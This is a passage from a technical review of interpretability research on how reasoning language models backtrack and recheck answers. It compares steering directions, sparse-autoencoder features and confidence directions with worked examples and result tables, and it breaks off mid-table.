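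The base model's direction and the distilled model's have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, far above the near-zero value expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. But the distilled model started as a copy of the base model, and both were given the same text, so their directions for almost anything might be about as similar. Ward and colleagues don't give the similarity for other behaviours, which would show whether 0.74 is high for this pair of models. The steering result is much better evidence of a shared representation.

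To test whether the effect was specific to the backtracking direction, they also steered with the model's average hidden state, random noise, a version that enlarged each hidden state, and directions for deduction and for restating the problem. The backtracking direction had a clearly larger effect on the use of "wait" than any of these. Random noise also had a small effect, and the text still made sense. A distilled model therefore seems to backtrack slightly more after any disturbance, so a steering experiment without a random control will overstate the effect of its direction.

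In the base model's empty column, "no backtracking" means only that the model didn't write "wait" or "hmm". A base model may use other words, like the "reconsider" in Zhu and colleagues' example. Zhu and colleagues got longer and more accurate answers by steering base Qwen models, but this doesn't contradict the result because they reported no count of reflections. They also found that steering models of this kind worked best when spread over several layers.

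Researchers could next combine the two methods by steering base Llama while it continues a distilled model's trace, where a reflection is already fairly likely. If steering still didn't make it backtrack more often, the case for a missing link in the base model would be much stronger.

### Is the direction just a push towards "Wait"?

Ward and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether their direction just makes that one word more likely. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, producing a score, or logit, for each token. A higher logit means a higher probability. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

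Ward and colleagues applied it to the steering direction and averaged the scores of the marker words:

s(v) = average of (w · v) over the tokens that contain "wait" or "but"

where w is a token's row in the matrix. As an invented example with two numbers per row, take v = (2, −1). If the row for "wait" is (1, 2) and the row for "but" is (1, 3), their scores are 0 and −1, so s is −0.5. A row of (1, 0) for "therefore" gives 2. Adding this v would directly favour "therefore" and slightly disfavour the marker words.

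The base model's direction at layer 10 steers the distilled model very effectively, although it had no significant positive score for the marker words. Directions from later layers did point towards those words but were worse at steering. If steering worked by boosting the words, one would expect the later directions to steer better.

However, the test includes every token that contains the letters "but", such as "button" and "attribute". A large vocabulary has many of these, and averaging over them could hide a real boost to "Wait". The higher scores in later layers show that the measure can detect a boost of some size, but a separate score for "wait" would have been more convincing.

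The logit lens also measures only the direction's direct effect on the output. A change made at layer 10 still passes through 22 more layers, and some of them must turn it into a higher score for "Wait", or the model wouldn't write the word. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that the direction raises that score directly, but leaves open whether the later layers make the model reconsider or mostly make it write the word.

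### Why a direction that steers can fail as a detector

Ward and colleagues measured how far each hidden state in an unsteered trace lies along this direction, and found that the direction is active almost everywhere. In a trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, tokens with a positive value appear throughout much of the text. They also found backtracking where the direction was inactive, and strong activity with no backtracking after it. If this direction were the model's signal to backtrack, its strength should rise just before the model backtracks.

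A real difference of means can still make a poor detector. Suppose a trace has 1,000 sentences, 20 of which come just before backtracking, and the direction is active in 18 of those 20 and in half of the other 980. The direction's average activation would differ clearly between the two groups, but only 18 of the 508 active sentences, or 3.5%, would come just before backtracking.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals that the model combines. In a simple version, the model adds up three signals, each between 0 and 1, and backtracks when the total passes 2. Knowing that one signal is at 0.9 doesn't help much in predicting whether the model will backtrack, because the total also depends on the other two. But adding 3 to that signal makes the model backtrack every time. This fits their observation that steering works at moderate strengths and not at small ones.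 They haven't identified the other signals. In their summary on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Lin and colleagues call the finding an existence proof that base models contain at least one representation of this kind.

### Borrowing the timing from a reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues tested the reuse hypothesis by trying to make a base model reason well. They steered the base model, using a reasoning model to choose when to steer.

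They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories with a small sparse autoencoder, and had another language model name the categories. For the distilled Llama, one category is "Self-Checking". They then ran the base model on the reasoning model's traces and found where it would have chosen a different next token. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token at those places. A small network, trained alongside the vectors, sets their strength.

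In the finished hybrid, the base model writes the answer. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's hidden state determines the category, and the software adds that category's vector to the base model's hidden state. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that this recovers:

share = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scores 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovers about 94% of the gap.

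In the October 2025 version of their paper, Venhoff and colleagues reported that hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap, and concluded that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining. The 2026 version covers nine pairs of models instead of four, and its conclusion is more qualified. The table shows the share of the gap recovered for six of the pairs. ORZ stands for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of models trained from base models with RLVR alone.

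| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RLVR | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RLVR | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RLVR | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
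| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |

On average, hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained with RLVR. The paper reports 11% for distilled models, but the average is 11% only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. Without it, the four distilled pairs average about 8.5%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones.

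The fairest comparison is among the three pairs that share Qwen2.5-32B as their base model, and the difference there is large. Control experiments on two of the RLVR pairs also show that the vectors matter. The complete method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500, compared with 20 to 28% when the category was chosen at random at each step. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

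Some of the recovered gap may have little to do with reasoning. The base models and hybrids got a bare question-and-answer prompt, while the reasoning models were told to reason step by step. With the bare prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored lower on GSM8K than its siblings with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which got 71.5% and 77.3%. A larger model is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so the prompt probably lowered its score. Steering could recover those points just by making the model write out its steps. On the harder MATH problems, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only about half of the gap.

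The scores for the distilled models are also surprisingly high. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gets 93.4% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 84.1% with a limit 16 times as high and an average response of almost 5,000 tokens. If the distilled models' scores are too high, the gap between them and the base models is overstated, and the share of it that the hybrids recover is understated. That can't explain the Llama pair's weak result, because its hybrid did no better than the base model on two of the three benchmarks and gained less than a point on the third.

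A bigger limitation is that the 76% is weak evidence about rechecking. The categories for ORZ-0.5B, ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-7B don't include one for checking or backtracking, and their hybrids mostly used vectors for calculating, planning and stating answers. The only printed example of a hybrid checking its work comes from the ORZ-32B pair. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, and then finds the right answer, 17. Without steering, the base model gets the problem wrong. None of the six categories that steered this response is for checking either, so the check may have come from the base model after the other steering had improved its approach.

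### A reused signal and a new response

Reasoning training seems to build rechecking partly from abilities the model already has. Partly trained models can correct a mistake after a "Wait,", and a direction from base Llama makes the distilled model backtrack. But the evidence doesn't support complete reuse, at least for distilled models. Base Llama did not backtrack when Ward and colleagues pushed it along that direction, and Venhoff and colleagues' trained vectors could not make the same base model reason like its distilled version. These two results came from very different methods, and both suggest that distillation changes what the model does with the signal.

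For RLVR, reuse looks more likely, but the evidence concerns reasoning in general rather than backtracking. Ward and colleagues studied one distilled 8-billion-parameter model, which learned to backtrack by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A model that learns to backtrack from its own attempts may rely on other signals. Venhoff and colleagues found a contrast between the two kinds of training that makes this a serious possibility. Qwen2.5-32B would be a good model to test this on, because researchers could compute one direction in it and steer all three of its descendants. Ward and colleagues also only added their direction and never removed it from an unsteered model, so we can't tell from their work how much of the distilled model's ordinary backtracking depends on it.

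Reinforcement learning also may not use a signal that exists in the base model. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B hardly backtracked after reinforcement learning unless it had first been trained on examples of backtracking. If that model contained a direction like the one in the related 8-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone didn't connect it to the behaviour.

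## What do the directions that control backtracking represent?

The simplest explanation for a direction that makes a model backtrack more often is that it makes the word "Wait" more likely. The direction could also represent a decision to revise, or low confidence in the current answer, which then leads the model to backtrack.

In the pen trace, the model writes "so the answer is €12" and then "Wait". A push towards the word "Wait" would make it more likely to appear, but the model might then just repeat €12. A push towards revising should also produce changes of plan that don't begin with a marker word, and should make the model change its answer more often. A push towards doubt should lower the confidence the model reports when asked how sure it is.

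These candidates may form a causal chain in which doubt leads to a decision to revise, which leads the model to write "Wait". If so, changing the model's confidence should change how often it writes "Wait", but directly making "Wait" more or less likely should not affect its confidence.

### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, started from the word. They trained a crosscoder on the distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters and its base model, using the residual stream after layer 15, and obtained 32,768 sparse features. They then cut the distilled model's traces just before the first "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the probability of that word:

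contribution ≈ f · (v · g)

This is attribution patching applied to single features. Here f is how active the feature is, v is its direction, and g is the slope of the probability of "wait". If f = 2, v = (1, −1) and g = (0.03, 0.01), then v · g = 0.02 and the feature's contribution is f(v · g) = 0.04. Switching the feature off would lower the probability of "wait" by about 4 percentage points.

They averaged the scores over 620 traces and kept the 50 strongest promoters of "wait" and the 50 strongest suppressors. In ordinary text, the promoters were most active on words such as "wait" and "But", usually in passages where the model backtracks or checks its work. The suppressors were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of a line of reasoning, and another on final answers.

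To see what the features do, the researchers steered with each of them at ten strengths, always on the same problem, which asks for three primes that add up to 100. They started at the token before the first "wait" and let the model write up to 200 tokens. Their examples show four kinds of behaviour:

- Restarting: the model writes that it should go back to the beginning and try another approach.
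- Recalling facts: it claims to remember something it has read, such as a new study about the US government.
- Expressing doubt: it repeats that it doesn't know which primes to find, or how many.
- Concluding: it writes that this is the only solution and ends the trace. When the researchers subtracted the same feature, it looked for another possibility instead.

Three of the four example features suppress "wait". A feature can therefore make the word less likely and still change the course of the reasoning, which is evidence against equating the word with the behaviour. But all the examples come from one prompt, and some of the labels are generous, since the "facts" have nothing to do with primes.

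The features that promote "wait" seem simply to make that word more likely, as Troitskii and colleagues suspect. When the researchers added these features, many quickly made the model produce only "WaitWait...", and when they subtracted them, "wait" disappeared. The researchers selected features by their effect on "wait", so it is unsurprising that they found some like this.

They also tested the four example features on 100 MATH-500 problems, 81 of which the model had solved without steering. They steered only the first 100 tokens because steering the whole response made it worse. Accuracy was 79%, 81% and 84% with the three suppressors, so any effect is too small to detect. The promoter lowered accuracy to 61%.

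Steering with any of the four features made responses 21 to 45% longer. If features that promote "wait" and features that suppress it both lengthen a trace, the extra length probably has little to do with what each feature represents. The steering vectors had 1.5 times the norm of the hidden state, and a random vector of that size, added near the start of a trace, might have the same effect.

### Features found without choosing a word first

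Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, learned features first and interpreted them afterwards, as Venhoff and colleagues did in their taxonomy of reasoning steps, rather than selecting features by their effect on one word. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on hidden states from the distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, taken at the line break after each step of the model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems. GPT-5 then labelled steps as backtracking or as reflection, here meaning only the re-examination of earlier work.

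On a two-dimensional map of the features, those most active on reflection steps and those most active on backtracking steps were close together, and both were further from the rest. To get a vector for reflection alone, Zhang and colleagues dropped the features that were strongly active on both and averaged the remaining ones. They then shrank or stretched the part of the hidden state that lies along this vector. On AIME 2025 problems, the average number of reflection steps changed as follows:

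| Part of the state along the vector | Reflection steps |
|---|---|
| Reversed, at half its size | 58.6 |
| Removed | 73.6 |
| Unchanged | 90.5 |
| Doubled | 131.0 |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 |

The counts rise steadily with steering strength. But removing the component entirely left 81% of the reflection steps, so the model doesn't depend on this vector for most of its reflection.

The researchers steered at the final layer, after which the model only converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Steering at a line break can therefore only change which token opens the next step, so the entire range from 58.6 to 166.9 must come from changing those opening tokens.

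The vector could plausibly work by making the word "Wait" more likely. After writing "Wait", the model usually continues with something that GPT-5 labels as reflection, because training has taught it what normally follows the word. The vector doesn't need to represent a decision or a doubt to have this effect.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for confidence features by searching for those that made the model's next-token predictions most certain. Steering with them reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Steps that had opened with "Wait" or "Alternatively" now more often opened with numbers. The features again came from the final layer, so "confidence" here means certainty about the next word. Low confidence in an answer can make a model predict "Wait" with high certainty.

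### Why sparse features may favour words

A sparse autoencoder may be more likely to find a feature for a word than for a way of reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows why in a simplified model.

Suppose that rechecking adds 1 to the hidden state along a direction for "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that together represent what the model is rechecking and how. Both parts have length 1, because √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. The features are trained with a penalty on their activity, which keeps them sparse. With a penalty of 0.4, the best solution in this example reduces every value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. The "wait" feature therefore stays active at 0.8, and the other 100 features are inactive.

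Ma and colleagues then tested real features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. One of the models was the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, with the sparse autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained. In each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, although the text still contained no reasoning. For the distilled Llama, the figure was 77% when the features were selected on mathematics traces and 59% when they were selected on more general traces.

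The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to help examine 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. For each feature, the model wrote a hypothesis about what activated it, then wrote ordinary text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Many of the features responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

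This is a good reason to distrust a feature's label when the only evidence for it is the text that activates the feature, but it is weaker evidence about backtracking. Ma and colleagues looked for features of reasoning in general, used passages of only 64 tokens, and chose their own features rather than testing the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had kept. A feature for deciding to revise might also respond to an inserted "Wait", because the word is good evidence that a revision is coming. Since no feature passed, it's hard to know whether a genuine one would have.

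### A direction built from the model's stated confidence

Some evidence links reflection to uncertainty. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, averaged the token probabilities in each sentence written by distilled models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Sentences with self-reflection tended to have lower averages, and on Countdown problems the averages rose as the model approached its final answer. But a low average may only mean that the model could have phrased the sentence in many ways. Cheng and colleagues measured token uncertainty in sentences that propose an answer, and found no significant link between it and whether the model then stopped.

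They had more success asking the models about their confidence directly. After each proposed answer, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probability of each digit. If a model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, its stated confidence is the weighted average, 7.2. The models were Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled Qwen, all with 32 billion parameters.

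Stated confidence by itself says little about what the model does next. Its rank correlation with stopping was 0.15 over all proposals and 0.22 within a trace, where the highest possible values were 0.59 and 0.57. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the model's internal confidence matters more than the number it reports, so they computed two directions:

- The confidence direction is the average hidden state for 100 proposals with high stated confidence, minus the average for 100 with low stated confidence. Both averages come from the last token of the appended sentence, where the model is about to write a digit.
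- The commitment direction is the average for final proposals, after which the model stops, minus the average for mid-trace proposals. These averages come from the last token of the proposal itself.

They added or subtracted each direction at a single token. To measure the effect on backtracking, they steered at the end of a proposal and recorded the probability that the next token would be one of the seven marker words. For stated confidence, they steered at the end of the appended sentence. The test set had 500 proposals for each model, about half of them final. The table shows the average changes for the version of each direction that did best on separate validation data.

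| Model | Direction | Marker word, direction added | Marker word, subtracted | Stated confidence, added | Stated confidence, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | −0.22 | +0.36 | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| | Commitment | −0.30 | +0.26 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | −0.22 | +0.42 | +1.0 | −3.3 |
| | Commitment | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Distilled Qwen | Confidence | −0.34 | +0.40 | +0.9 | −5.2 |
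| | Commitment | −0.38 | +0.43 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The confidence direction changes the probability of a marker word about as much as the commitment direction does, even though it comes from a different sentence and a different task. The reverse doesn't hold. The commitment direction changes stated confidence by less than one point on the ten-point scale. (The confidence direction adds only about one point because many proposals start near the maximum of 9.)

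One would expect this pattern if doubt comes earlier in the chain than the word. The two directions are also nearly orthogonal. In the layers around the best site for the confidence direction, their cosine similarity averaged 0.028 and never exceeded 0.122. Steering along two very different directions can therefore change the next word in the same way.

The logit lens gives similar results, most clearly in Olmo 3. The positive side of its confidence direction promotes words such as "flawless" and "perfected", and the negative side promotes words such as "questionable" and "uncertain". The negative side of its commitment direction promotes "However" and "But", and the top token on the positive side is the start of the tag that ends the trace. The commitment direction therefore seems to act directly on the words that continue or end the reasoning.

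Cheng and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the transfer. First, the confidence direction might only separate proposals likely to precede a marker word from the rest. They built a direction from that difference, and it changed the probability of a marker word more than any other direction did but barely affected stated confidence. Second, models become more confident as a trace goes on, so the confidence direction might only separate late proposals from early ones. When they matched the two groups by position, the difference in position shrank by 83%, but the direction kept 89% of its effect on the marker words.

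A comparison with a random direction would also have been useful, because a push of strength 1 is very large. The main formula uses the plain difference between the averages, but the appendix scales each push to the average length of the hidden state. The asymmetry also needs a better test. The researchers added the commitment direction when the model was already about to write a digit, and by then a push towards stopping may have nothing left to change. They could instead add it at the proposal and then ask the model how confident it is.

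### Does the signal vary with backtracking when nobody steers?

Ward and colleagues' direction steered backtracking well but was a poor detector of it, because it was active almost everywhere. The confidence direction is a better detector. In unsteered traces, a marker word was less likely to follow a proposal whose hidden state lay further towards high confidence, with rank correlations of −0.68 in Olmo 3, −0.60 in Qwen 3 and −0.46 in the distilled Qwen.

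The position along the direction also predicted stopping in two of the three models, with correlations of 0.49 in Olmo 3 and 0.64 in Qwen 3. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether it stopped, but the position along the direction still predicted stopping, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.58. The hidden state evidently contains information about the decision to stop that is missing from the stated confidence.

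In the distilled Qwen, the correlation with stopping was zero. Cheng and colleagues point out that Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 went through RLVR and this model didn't. Imitating traces may teach a model when to write "Wait" without connecting its confidence to the decision to finish. This is only a possibility, because the comparison includes just one distilled model and two others that differ in many ways. It would fit the earlier evidence that distillation and RLVR use a base model's abilities differently.

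### From the next word to the rest of the trace

A model that becomes less likely to write "Wait" may still keep reasoning. Cheng and colleagues selected mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a marker word, and added the confidence direction only at the last token of the proposal. In Qwen 3, the probability of a marker word fell from 83% to about 13%. But the share of traces that ended within the next 128 tokens rose only from 7% to 22%, because in most cases the model carried on reasoning using different words.

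By contrast, adding a confident sentence to the trace, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", lowered the probability of a marker word by only 14 points but raised the share of traces that soon ended by 27 points. Much of this increase came from repeating the answer, since a neutral sentence that repeated it raised the share by 18 points. Models often state an answer twice just before they stop, so repeating an answer may itself cue them to finish.

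Steering every token after a proposal had much larger effects. The next table compares steered and unsteered continuations from the same mid-trace proposals. The accuracy figures also include continuations from final proposals.

| Model | Confidence | Further proposals | Tokens | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Raised | −6.2 | −1,906 | −0.6 |
| | Lowered | +6.0 | +3,472 | +0.2 |
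| Qwen 3 | Raised | −2.0 | −618 | −0.6 |
| | Lowered | +4.9 | +2,183 | −0.7 |
| Distilled Qwen | Raised | −4.4 | −1,446 | 0.0 |
| | Lowered | +3.3 | +1,877 | −1.2 |

On average, raising confidence removed 4.2 proposals and 1,323 tokens, and lowering it added 4.8 proposals and 2,511 tokens. The changes in accuracy are small partly because the table shows the best strength for each model, and the researchers preferred strengths that kept accuracy steady. At twice the strength shown, lowering confidence reduced Qwen 3's accuracy by 41 points. The commitment direction reduced proposals and tokens by similar amounts at its best strengths, but at a strength of 0.75 it reduced Olmo 3's accuracy by 68 points, compared with 0.6 points for the confidence direction.

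The wording of the reasoning changes along with its length. In one AIME problem, Olmo 3 wrote that it couldn't find a better configuration, proposed 107, and then began to doubt it. When the researchers raised its confidence and had it write the sentence again, it claimed to have consistently arrived at 107, repeated the answer and stopped. The answer was right both times, and the model described its evidence differently even though the evidence was the same.

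### Does lower confidence lead to more revision?

Since most proposals only repeat an earlier answer, Cheng and colleagues also counted changes of answer. They selected wrong proposals on problems where the model had proposed the right answer somewhere in its traces, and right proposals on problems where it had ended up wrong in at least one trace. Adding up their results for the three models gives these shares:

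| | Confidence lowered | Unsteered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposal, right final answer | 18.3% | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Right proposal, wrong final answer | 11.2% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

Lower confidence is followed by more corrections and more abandoned right answers, and higher confidence by fewer of both. A direction that represented error detection should increase corrections without also making the model abandon right answers. This one seems to affect how readily the model changes its answer, whether or not that answer is right, so it differs from the correctness signal that probes try to read.

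The differences are small, though. Lowering confidence produced 15 more corrections in 744 continuations, many of which come from the same problems. It added far more proposals, three to six per mid-trace continuation, but most of these restate the same answer, much as in unsteered traces.

Timing also seems to matter. In another test, Cheng and colleagues raised confidence slightly for the rest of the response, starting either at the first token or only after 5,000 tokens. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

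| Model | Length, from the start | Accuracy, from the start | Length, after 5,000 tokens | Accuracy, after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| Distilled Qwen | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Their explanation is that too much confidence early on makes the model commit to pivotal steps when it should have backtracked. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 was 80.8% without steering, 75.8% with steering from the start and 79.2% with the delay. But the distilled Qwen did worse on AIME with the delay, at 58.3% compared with 60.8%. Only Olmo 3's average loss from early steering was clearly larger than chance would produce. The delay also works partly because short responses end before steering begins. Answers to GSM8K problems are usually well under 5,000 tokens, so most were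 never steered.

### How far the candidates can be told apart

The easiest candidate to identify is a direct increase in the probability of "Wait". This explains many of the promoters that Troitskii and colleagues found and all of the effect that Zhang and colleagues produced at the final layer. It can't explain the confidence direction, which also changes the confidence score a model reports when asked. Ward and colleagues' direction didn't favour the marker words under the logit lens, so it may be similar to the confidence direction, but they didn't measure stated confidence.

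Doubt is therefore the best-supported explanation for at least one direction that controls backtracking, although calling it a "confidence" direction may be too narrow. Words like "flawless" and "questionable" judge quality, so the direction might represent approval in general. Asking a steered model to rate someone else's essay from 0 to 9 would help to settle this. If steering raised that rating too, the direction would represent more than the model's confidence in its own answer.

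The evidence for a separate decision to revise is much weaker. Every direction here changes how often a model rechecks its answer far more than how often it revises it. Yet Cheng and colleagues noticed that models sometimes stop while still uncertain, writing that they have spent a lot of time and will go with the answer they have, so something besides confidence must affect when a model stops. A direction for the decision to stop should change whether the model stops without changing its stated confidence. The commitment direction comes closest, but in Olmo 3 it seems mostly to make particular words and the closing tag more likely.

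## What does steering cost, and where does control fail?

Researchers steer reflection to make a model recheck more or less often, to get the same accuracy from shorter traces, or to get more right answers. Steering clearly changes how often a model rechecks. It also shortens traces, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and there is little evidence that it makes models reason better.

### A direction made by editing text

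Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a steering direction without collecting a large set of labelled examples. Vitenko first trained two helper models on hidden states from layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. One of them, the verbalizer, reads a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads a description and produces a hidden state. The direction itself came from a single trace, in which the model solves a competition geometry problem:

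1. Vitenko found the 35 paragraph breaks in the trace that come just before a word such as "Wait" or "But".
2. The verbalizer described the hidden state at each break. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next, for example a question about a possible miscalculation.
3. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed text, which predicts that the model will carry on with a sentence like "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows."
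4. The reconstructor turned both versions into hidden states, and Vitenko subtracted the original from the edited one.
5. The direction N is the average of the 35 differences, with each difference and the final average scaled to length 1.

N therefore points from doubting towards carrying on. While the model writes, software adds N at every paragraph break in the trace after the first 256 tokens:

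h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · N

If the hidden state h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the steering direction N is (0.6, −0.8), the new state is (4.5, 2) at α = 0.5 and (6, 0) at α = 1. For Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko mostly used α = 1, which adds a vector as long as the hidden state.

Single edits at a quarter of that strength already had the intended effects. Without an edit, the model expressed doubt after 8.8% of ordinary paragraph breaks. An edit that predicts doubt raised this to 35.1%, while a random vector of the same length gave 6.5%. Just before a "Wait", the model normally expressed doubt in 96.5% of cases. An edit that predicts a continuation lowered this to 74.2%, compared with 94.1% for a random vector.

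The next table shows results for whole responses on MATH-500. A doubt paragraph is one whose first sentence contains any of 13 English words or phrases. The difference of means is between states before "Wait" and states before ordinary paragraphs. The prompt was an instruction to solve concisely and avoid repetition.

| Method | Tokens | Doubt paragraphs | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | −31.3% | −88.9% | −3.05 |
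| Difference of means | −20.1% | −77.3% | −1.45 |
| Prompt to be concise | −23.9% | −29% | −1.75 |
| Three random directions | +5.2% to +7.6% | −33% to +5% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

All three random directions made responses slightly longer, so N doesn't save tokens just by disturbing the model. But one of them also removed a third of the doubt paragraphs, which is another reason not to rely on marker words alone. The 89% for N probably overestimates the share of checks lost, because the count covers only English and the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses on hard competition problems.

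N also seems to represent more than an absence of doubt. In a smaller test, N and the difference of means each removed about 90% of the doubt paragraphs, but N shortened the median trace by 55%, while the difference of means shortened it by only 27%. It isn't clear how much the descriptions contribute to N's effect. The two helper models reproduce hidden states from reasoning traces much less accurately than those from ordinary text, and Vitenko didn't test whether two handwritten sentences would give the same direction without a description of a real state.

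Subtracting N at a quarter strength raised the number of doubt paragraphs from 28.7 to 53.2 per response on 400 questions, mostly from GSM8K. The unsteered model solves only about 55% of these questions, so there were plenty of mistakes for extra checking to catch. But accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with a margin of error of about ±3 points.

Vitenko also tried to build a direction towards doubt by writing doubt into the same 35 descriptions. Adding this direction didn't change the number of doubt paragraphs, perhaps because the model was already about to express doubt at all 35 places.

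### Shorter traces at nearly the same accuracy

Reducing reflection can also weaken useful reasoning, because a difference of means contains more than reflection. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, try to remove some of the unwanted part before they steer:

1. At each layer, they subtract the average hidden state at non-reflective positions from the average at reflective ones. The examples come from 150 MATH-500 problems.
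2. They reduce noise by keeping only the part of this difference that lies along the main ways in which the states vary.
3. They average all the states from both groups. All of them come from reasoning traces, so the researchers treat this average as an estimate of what reasoning states share, and remove the part of the direction that lies along it.
4. They test each layer separately and keep those where stronger steering steadily reduces reflection without making the model repeat itself endlessly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they kept 14 of 44 candidate layers.

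The third step is a short calculation:

d = r − (r · μ) · μ

Here r is the direction before this step, and μ is the shared average scaled to length 1. If r = (2, 1) and μ = (0.6, 0.8), then r · μ = 2, so d = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to μ. The method then scales d to length 1, although d already has length 1 in this example.

To steer, the researchers shrink the part of each hidden state that lies along d:

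h′ = h − (1 − α) · (h · d) · d

Steering multiplies the state's component along the direction d by α, so α = 1 changes nothing and α = 0 removes that component. The state (5, 0) has a component of 4 along d, which α = 0.7 reduces to 2.8. The state (3, 4) has no component along d, so steering doesn't change it.

At their chosen setting for each model, Hu and colleagues saved 16.9% of reasoning tokens on average over six combinations of model and benchmark.

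| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | −21.8% | 95.1% → 94.9% |
| | GPQA Diamond | −21.0% | 71.9% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | −6.6% | 93.6% → 93.2% |
| | GPQA Diamond | −9.6% | 57.6% → 56.1% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | −26.4% | 75.6% → 74.8% |
| | GPQA Diamond | −15.8% | 65.2% → 63.1% |

Accuracy fell in all six, by about 1.1 points on average. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it would be surprising if all six were. QwQ-32B's results on MATH-500 also need some caution. Other researchers measured similar accuracy for it on AIME 2024, which is much harder, so something in the prompts or scoring probably lowered its score here.

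Hu and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy stayed within one point of the original under steering. It did on MATH-500, including the 350 problems they hadn't used to build the direction. On GPQA Diamond, the data can't rule out a loss of more than four points. The researchers also chose α = 0.7 for this model after seeing these results. Their most convincing test used 500 new problems and a protocol fixed in advance. In that test, steering saved 21.0% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of more than one point.

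Hu and colleagues conclude that removing the shared part protects useful reasoning, but their evidence doesn't separate this from the effect of a smaller push. Without that step, steering saved 43.4% of tokens on GPQA Diamond instead of 20.9%, and accuracy was 67.2% instead of 70.7%. The push is larger without the step because hidden states often lie largely along their own average, so a direction that overlaps even slightly with this average may remove much more from each state. In the example, (3, 4) has a large component along (2, 1) and none along d. A fairer test would weaken the uncorrected direction until it also saved about 21% of tokens and then compare accuracy. The accuracy difference is also only seven questions out of 198.

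*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) targets length directly. Hu and colleagues describe the method as learning a direction from pairs of wordy and concise traces, so it doesn't need labels for reflection. Steering with this direction might remove wordy phrasing and intermediate steps as well as checks, and the number of tokens saved doesn't show which of these were removed.

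Vitenko compared several ways to shorten traces on Qwen3-1.7B, using the same 400 MATH problems for each. SEAL, a 2025 steering method, uses a difference of means between passages that reflect or change approach and passages that carry out steps. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at each "Wait" and stops the trace if the model's confidence in that answer is high enough.

| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy (points) |
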